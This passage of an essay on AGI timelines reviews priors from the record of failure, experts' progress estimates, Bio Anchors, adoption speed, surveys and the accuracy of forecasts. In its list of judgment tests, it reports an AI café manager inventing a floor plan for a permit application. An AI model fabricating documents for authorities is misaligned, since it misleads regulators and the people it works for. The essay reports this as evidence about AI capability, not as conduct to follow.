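Most of their arguments are about when AI will be able to do all of people's cognitive work. These arguments draw on the long record of failure, experts' estimates of progress in their own fields, the computing power of the brain, and abilities that AI lacks. The argument from slow adoption is that companies and governments could take decades to put even a very capable AI to work. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu combine both kinds of argument, because they expect AI to gain its remaining abilities only as the industry around it grows.

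### Seventy years without success

AI became a research field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. One of its aims from the start was to build human-level machines, and nobody has built one yet. Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used to predict a biased coin, can turn this record into a forecast. It treats each year as a trial that might have produced AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. If all N trials so far have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1 / (N + 2). After 70 failures, that is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent.

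The chance of 30 more failures in a row is 71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 100/101, which cancels to 71/101, or about 70 percent. So the rule gives about a 30 percent chance of AGI within 30 years, and a 50 percent chance within 71 years, by 2097.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found that the rule is far too optimistic, even though these dates sound cautious. With no trials to learn from, it gives success a 50 percent chance. The scientists at Dartmouth should therefore have expected a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The result also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. The ten-year chance is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly ones.

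Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible starting chance and then update it in the same way. If the chance in the first year is 1/F, it falls to 1/(F + N) after N failures, and

chance of no AGI in the next k years = (F + N − 1) ÷ (F + N − 1 + k)

With a starting chance of 1 in 300, the chance of not reaching AGI in the next 30 years is 369 ÷ 399, which leaves about a 7.5 percent chance of reaching it.

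| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2056 | Years until the chance reaches 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 30% | 71 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 169 |
| 1 in 300 | 7.5% | 369 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | 1,069 |

Davidson favored starting chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. These came partly from comparisons with other ambitious projects in science and technology. In a list of 11 such projects, the median time to completion was 75 years. Davidson calls all these comparisons fairly weak.

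The starting chance matters much more than the 70 years of failure. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, someone in 1956 would have given AGI about a 9 percent chance of arriving in the first 30 years. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next 30 years is still 7.5 percent. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI in the near future. Someone more confident in the starting chance should lower it even less. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which 100 failures lower a chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, or only to 1 in 110, depending on that confidence.

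Counting calendar years also gives 1960, when a few researchers worked on very weak computers, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 percent increase in total research effort, or in the compute used for the largest AI system, as a trial. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain many trials. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent with research effort and 15 percent with compute. After combining the methods and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

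The method ignores how close AI already is to AGI. Davidson compared it to the reasoning of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much research had taken place and that AGI did not exist. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term chances too high, because the best AI was nowhere near human level. By late 2026 the omission makes them too low, because AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and has solved a Millennium Prize problem. So 7.5 percent may be a fair estimate for someone who knows nothing about today's AI, but it is a poor one for anyone else.

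El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that nobody had observed an AI that kept improving itself in the sixty years since Good's paper. El Louadi also found that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold. But gains on an exam have to shrink as scores approach 100 percent. The sixty-year record is also much weaker evidence now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic.

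### Experts' estimates of their own fields

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson proposed asking people who had worked on AI for 20 years how far their own field had moved toward human-level ability in that time. He guessed 5 to 10 percent of the way for the work he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. Between 2012 and 2017 he put the question to experts he met at conferences. He asked them to judge each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that they would not pick out the areas that happened to do well. The table projects some of their answers forward at a constant pace.

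| Expert and field | Progress in 20 years | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, language (2013) | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation (2012) | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy (2012) | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping (2014) | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction (2013) | Already past human level | 0 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at the current pace, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated from all the survey answers in the same way and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

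The result depends heavily on who answers. AI Impacts applied the same arithmetic to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and got a median of only 36 years. Answers from researchers with under ten years in their field implied 24 years, while answers from those with at least 20 years, of whom there were only eight, implied 142. The more experienced researchers may have been better at judging how much work remained. But they were also averaging over the slow decades before neural networks succeeded, and two-thirds of all respondents said that progress was accelerating.

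Percentages are also a poor way to measure progress in anything that grows by multiplication. Suppose someone has $1,000, wants about $1 million, and doubles the money every year. After five years there is $32,000, about 3 percent of the way. The rest takes only five more years, because the first five doublings were half of the ten required, but a projection of 3 percent per five years would put it at 160 years. An expert who saw a field move 5 percent of the way in 20 years could have been in a similar position.

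The method failed badly for language. Cardie gave one of the most optimistic answers, and it still put human-level language ability near the end of this century. About a decade later, language models could write, translate and answer questions better than most people. The estimate for robotic grasping has held up better, because robots' hands are still clumsy compared with people's. Even there, Dollar reported that progress was accelerating. Hanson's poll is therefore a useful reminder that some fields move much more slowly than others, but little evidence now supports his date for AI as a whole.

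### Matching the computing power of the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when AGI would arrive from the amount of computation it would need. Cotra's report, usually called "Bio Anchors", based some of its estimates on the computation a human brain performs. The highest estimate counted the computation in the brains of all animals over the history of evolution. Cotra weighted the estimates, projected how quickly developers would gain effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), and calculated when they would have enough. The central date was in the early 2050s.

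Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at the forecast. Cotra had correctly expected AI to improve mainly through scaling, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent, or a threefold gain. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

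GPT-3, the best language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If AGI required a trillion times as much effective compute, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in less than 12 years, by about 2032.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks, where the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress toward human-level AI would be slower, because nobody could measure it directly and it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Later research found instead that algorithms improve fastest on the hardest tasks, where easy gains remain.

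This method once supported a wait of decades, but it now supports a short one. By 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to about 2040. Davidson's 2023 model added AI's own help with research and gave 2043. The analyst John Crox later put measured growth rates into that model and got 2030.

The change doesn't prove that the method is right. Yudkowsky rejected the comparisons with biology and expected new kinds of AI that steady growth in effective compute could not describe. Astral Codex Ten sees no such break so far, but credits his separate argument that if existing methods would have taken until the 2050s, researchers would have had decades to find better ones, so AGI was likely to come earlier in either case. It is also uncertain whether an AI with as much computation as a brain would have the same abilities.

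Cotra has kept revising her forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She had expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. She still thought AI was worse than people at research judgment and creativity.

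### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011 that Kurzweil's singularity would not arrive by 2045, because faster computers are useless without the right software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they thought people could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.

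Allen and Greaves thought that all three would take too long. The more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, an effect they called the complexity brake. Copying a brain runs into the same problem, because a scan is of little use if scientists don't know how the parts behave. They expected the brake to slow AI research as well, and saw no sign that the field was improving exponentially.

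AI Impacts objected that they had no measurements of how fast either science was progressing. Slow progress and a long way to go are consistent with AGI taking either 30 years or 300.

The larger mistake was overestimating how much people would have to understand. According to a passage of the article reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, the singularity could come on Kurzweil's schedule only if progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain" became much faster. Developers of language models didn't need that understanding. Because training is automatic, a company can build a model that writes good software without knowing how the model does it. The complexity brake slows human understanding, and neural networks made progress in AI depend less on that understanding. The brake is still a serious objection to copying a brain.

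### Learning on the job and open-ended judgment

Today, people who expect a long wait usually point to abilities that AI lacks, such as learning on the job. A new employee gradually gets to know the company, its customers and its software. A language model normally keeps the same weights after training, so it has to rely on notes and whatever fits in its working memory.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin notes that METR's time horizon compares AI with professionals who have never seen the software before. People who worked on it every day might finish in a tenth of the time, so AI would look less impressive beside them. The time horizon is also the length of task at which AI succeeds only half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, AI always succeeds on about a third of those tasks, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. Retrying can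 fix some failures, but a company that dismissed its staff would have nobody to do the work that AI never completes.

However, AI has already become much more useful without solving this problem. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin found no advance in continual learning that explained the change. More data and compute had made models reliable enough at each step to finish long tasks.

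Wiblin considers open-ended judgment the best argument for a long wait. Many jobs involve deciding what to work on and dealing with odd problems, and they give too little quick, clear feedback for AI to learn from easily. He reviewed several tests in July 2026:

- **A simulated vending machine.** AI models started with $500 and made about $10,000. The designers think a good human player could make over $60,000.
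- **A real café in Stockholm.** An AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
- **A month of office work.** On projects with thousands of messy files, Claude Fable 5 did better than any other model but met every requirement only about 3 percent of the time.
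- **Research decisions.** When Anthropic's researchers had taken a wrong turn, Claude Mythos suggested a better direction 64 percent of the time. When they thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20 percent of the time. AI models judged both results.

Some of these comparisons are harsh, since most new cafés fail under human managers too. But on short, clearly described office tasks, graders preferred the human's work to Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time, so there was a real gap between how well it did tidy work and how well it did messy work.

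The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, is a good test of whether that gap is closing. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

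A sixteenfold rise in about a year is strong evidence against the idea that AI improves only at mathematics and programming. Wiblin lists the size of spillovers from those fields to other work as one of the main unknowns, and this result suggests that they are large, unless developers trained their models on very similar projects. Still, the best model fell short on most of the projects. Freelance projects also come with a client's description of what to make and end with a finished product to inspect, so they are more clearly defined than running a café.

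Forecasts of what AI can't do have quickly become outdated. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of the year, including organizing a wedding for 100 guests and writing a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By September AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Robots and driverless cars

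Physical skill is the other ability that people often name. It matters for automating all jobs, but AGI as defined here covers only cognitive work, so clumsy robots alone would not delay AGI.

Robots are also getting less clumsy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96 percent of the time. That is impressive for a trial, but a robot that failed once in every 25 attempts would need a person nearby. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. This is further evidence that general training can carry over to new kinds of work, though a simulation is easier than a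 real kitchen.

Driverless cars have had far longer to mature. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and by November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. According to Fortune, Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides across the country.

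So a machine can be much safer than people on average and still handle unusual situations badly. The cars also show how long it can take to get from a promising prototype to wide use, even for a company with plenty of money and a product that works.

### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focused on this kind of delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Each step has its own pace, and they expect the whole process to take decades, as it did for electricity.

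One reason is that people rightly test new systems slowly when mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals. Organizations also have to change how they work before they benefit from a new tool. And counting users can exaggerate how much a technology matters. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

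AI companies' revenue has since grown much faster than this picture suggests. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $50 billion a year by mid-2026, and that over the previous six months it had grown at a rate equivalent to eightfold a year. He expected the two to reach an annual rate of over $200 billion by December. That would still be less than 0.2 percent of world output, so adoption can be extremely fast by the standards of earlier technologies while most of the economy changes little.

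Slow adoption is not a reason to expect AGI itself to come late. An AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the 69-year gap between capability and full automation suggests that many AI researchers make a similar distinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument has a limit. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote later in 2025 with members of the *AI 2027* team, both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI is close, and the speed at which factories adopted electric motors doesn't help answer that question.

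### Does AGI have to wait for the economy to grow?

Adoption could delay AGI indirectly if AI needs a much larger industry to supply its chips and data. Erdil and Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI, made this case to Patel in a 2025 interview. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in roughly a decade. They thought AI had gained about one major ability for every three orders of magnitude, first playing games, then using language, then reasoning. It still lacked several abilities that full automation requires, such as staying on course through a long project. But they thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before the cost of training became a noticeable share of the world economy, around 2030.

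After that, compute could grow only as fast as the world built chip factories and power plants. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it increases a thousandfold in less than five years. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20 percent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 38 years, or about 13 if the computing power from each machine also rose by 40 percent a year. Wiblin, too, expects such a slowdown, because by 2030 AI will be using so many of the world's chips that its developers can't get many more by taking them from phones and games.

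Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to eventually produce explosive economic growth, not stagnation. In their view, AI will take over some work and the economy will grow. That growth will pay for more compute and produce more data from real jobs, which will allow AI to take over more work. They compare talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, because the growth would come from many industries expanding together.

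Erdil and Besiroglu loosely inferred their rule of one ability per three orders of magnitude of compute from a short history, and recent progress fits it poorly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months, and no developer's training compute grew a thousandfold in that time. Better algorithms and training data can evidently produce some of the gains that they expected to come from more chips. Their point about data is harder to dismiss. If managing a café takes experience that can be gained only in cafés, AI may have to run many of them to learn how.

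AI that did all the world's work would replace wages of perhaps $60 trillion a year, about 300 times the revenue Wiblin expects from the two companies. Their revenue would reach that level in about five years if it tripled every year, or in 14 if it grew by 50 percent a year. But AI could do the same work for much less than people charge, so revenue might never have to rise that far.

Erdil now works at Google DeepMind. He has shortened his forecast somewhat since 2025, when he wrote in an essay on timelines that he expected full automation of remote work to take about 20 years. The main dispute is still whether better software could remove the need for the extra chips and data. In a November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed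 stock of chips within three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Yet even Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest computer game store, and that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

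## What do forecasters predict, and how accurate have they been?

Most experts expect AGI much later than Kokotajlo does. The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026. The institute regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

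The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

The institute's definition of AGI is also demanding. A commercial system must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. An AI that could do all AI research but was a mediocre lawyer would not qualify, so a takeoff could begin before AGI in this sense existed.

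The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that it will matter about as much as electricity, 24 percent that it will matter as much as agriculture, and 11 percent that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their ratings since the summer of 2025, and superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much.

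### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. Its main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which it calls high-level machine intelligence. A smaller group instead estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labor.

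| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of machines better at every task | Even chance of all occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 results come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the 2023 results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave 2059 for the first question, but a later correction to the data changed it to 2060.

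The date researchers predicted for machines outperforming humans at every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and the predicted dates for those moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later.

Small changes in wording can also shift the answers by more than a decade. AI Impacts asked half the respondents in which year the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, respondents to the first version put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, while respondents to the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts combined the two sets of answers to get its published date of 2047.

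### Why the two questions give dates 69 years apart

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better than people at every task should also be able to do every job. Yet in all three surveys, the forecast date for every job was more than sixty years later than the date for every task. Both questions asked respondents to think about what is feasible and ignore adoption, so the time AI would need to spread through the economy should not explain the gap.

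Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, or may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Only the first question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the second question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious.

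AI researchers' answers about their own profession are especially hard to reconcile. In 2016, respondents who had gone to college in North America gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 74 years, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to replace AI researchers only within about 124 years. In 2023, the jobs that respondents most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics. Arguments for a hard takeoff depend on the opposite order, with AI research automated before most other work.

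These surveys are therefore a poor guide to the actual date. They are more useful for showing how opinion changes, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost constant.

### Their answers on an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asked what would happen after machines became better at every task. The table gives the median answers.

| After machines are better at every task | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
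|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Researchers' forecasts of when such machines would arrive changed between surveys, but their forecasts of how fast progress would be afterwards hardly did. Respondents also read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent in each survey gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In 2022, 33 percent considered it likely or quite likely to be correct and 46 percent unlikely or quite unlikely, according to AI Impacts.

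The 10 percent in the third row covers a two-year period that starts only once machines do everything better and more cheaply than human workers, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff. In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up enormously once AI can do AI research, which could happen before AI masters every other job. Someone who expected AI to go from AGI to outperforming human workers at everything within six months could still have answered 10 percent.

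### Forecasts from late 2026

Forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events, give earlier dates for AGI than the expert surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from these sites and markets are in the 2030s. On Metaculus, one of the best-known sites, forecasts for AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five years away in 2025, even for questions that required skill with robots.

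Leaders of AI companies have given even earlier dates for automating AI research. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was a few years away.

On November 27, 2026, Patel published the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 percent. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated during 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even Erdil's was high enough for society to need a plan.

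Patel had announced a change of position two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, superintelligence had seemed to Patel at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's progress in mathematics. Another was evidence from inside AI companies. For example, OpenAI reported that the researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

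More than twenty researchers published a joint warning on September 28, 2026, through a University of Cambridge program. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they wrote that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They cited "tentative extrapolations" in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. An earlier METR pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, projected that AI would match human researchers on projects of that length in under a decade if trends held.

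The joint paper warns about what could happen but doesn't commit its authors to a date for superintelligence. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they considered an explosion far from certain because limited computing power, difficulty in automating research, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. They asked governments to require incident reports and prepare ways to pause some AI work.

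### Early predictions were too optimistic

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That same year, Good thought that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Both dates passed decades ago without such a machine.

Vinge's prediction from 1993 has done better. The thirty years he gave for superhuman intelligence ended in 2023 without it, but his outer limit of 2030 is still four years away. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is also still in the future. It was more than thirty years earlier than the median in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, but it is now close to the dates that many forecasters give.

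In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like non-experts'. A date about twenty years away is near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to check soon, so it may be weak evidence about the technology. This is a reason to be suspicious of a lone forecaster who names such a date, but it doesn't apply to the dates Kokotajlo and Patel give, which are much nearer.

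### Recent forecasts have often been too cautious

Since about 2020, experts have more often erred by predicting advances too late. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. It took less than three. The forecast also fit badly with their other answers, because it was three years later than their date for machines that could do every task better than people.

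Forecasters got some dates roughly right. In 2016 they expected AI to translate about as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages by 2024 and to write high-school essays by 2026. It could do both by about then or a little sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have also underestimated progress in programming. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems when the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The problems change, so later scores could be lower, but the 2030 forecast was probably years too late.

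In spring 2026, the same panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' longer forecast implies that they expected progress to slow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their record on programming gives little reason to trust that part of the forecast.

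Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. It is the best recent test of forecasters who expect rapid progress.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 81% |
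| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for AI's test scores were good overall, with some too high and others too low. The revenue forecast was much worse, partly because the survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even someone who started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have predicted too little, at $19 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

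These forecasters were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI, since half of them expected machines to be better than humans at every task by 2030. Yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half, which is evidence against the common view that AI's commercial usefulness always lags behind its test scores. They didn't underestimate everything, since they expected the public to worry much more about technology than it did.

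### Has *AI 2027* been right so far?

The decisive events in *AI 2027* take place in 2027, so its main prediction is still untested. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved away from the scenario and back. He now thinks AI research as a whole will probably be automated in 2027, which is close to the original story. The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040*, but the year in the title is not Kokotajlo's new date for superintelligence.

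AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, which broadly fits the scenario. But the scenario forecasts a 21-fold speed-up in software progress at a later stage, and Cotra's arithmetic implies only a two- to threefold speed-up at Anthropic so far. Research would have to accelerate much further within the next year for the scenario to come true on time.

The 2025 survey was partly a test of the outlook behind *AI 2027*, but the good forecasts of test scores don't clearly support it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the participants' median date for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI found that people who expected it after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. Someone can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about how much better AI must get before it can replace people. Erdil, for example, has disagreed with the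 *AI 2027* team more about what the tests mean than about how quickly scores will rise.

### Who answers, and what they have to gain

Survey results differ partly because different people take part. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a well-known survey in which respondents gave an even chance of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI and were also the most willing to answer. People who choose to work on AGI are more likely to think it achievable.

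AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to every author it could find from six leading publications, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, and offering $50 for taking part. Its *FAQ* explains that people worried about the dangers of AI were probably more likely to reply, but that only about 10 percent of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often and expected earlier dates, so a balanced sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

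Even a representative sample of AI researchers is not selected for forecasting skill. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and respondents gain nothing by being right. In 2016, 82 percent of respondents worked at universities, where few people see the strongest unreleased models. The answers also go out of date quickly. The 2023 results were already two years old when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published them in a journal.

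The 421 people in the 2025 survey came mostly through one newsletter and posts on the social network X. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their success in predicting test scores is therefore weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general would have done.

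Interviews can reach people with better information. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, because it could automate AI research. The sample is small, so the interviews are better evidence of how such researchers think than of how common each view is.

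People inside AI companies know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the most money at stake. A belief that superintelligence is near helps a company raise money and recruit staff. It can also lead to regulation, which the September 2026 paper, written in a personal capacity, requested. Employees' opinions also don't always follow their employer's interest. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and expects a much longer wait than Kokotajlo, who has left OpenAI.

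Summaries of survey results can also distort forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) originally said that the average expert gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. But the survey had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that this scenario was the closest match to what had happened. An expert could be certain that the scenario wouldn't happen and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, an online announcement of the panel, objected.

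Forecasters who give distant dates also face less risk of embarrassment. By 2030 anyone will be able to check Patel's prediction, while the median date from AI Impacts' last published survey will still be 17 years away. Even a missed date would be only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, because events given slightly more than a 50 percent chance should fail to happen almost half the time.

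## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

Allen and Greaves's complexity brake still applies to emulating a brain, because the copy has to reproduce the original's parts and how they interact.

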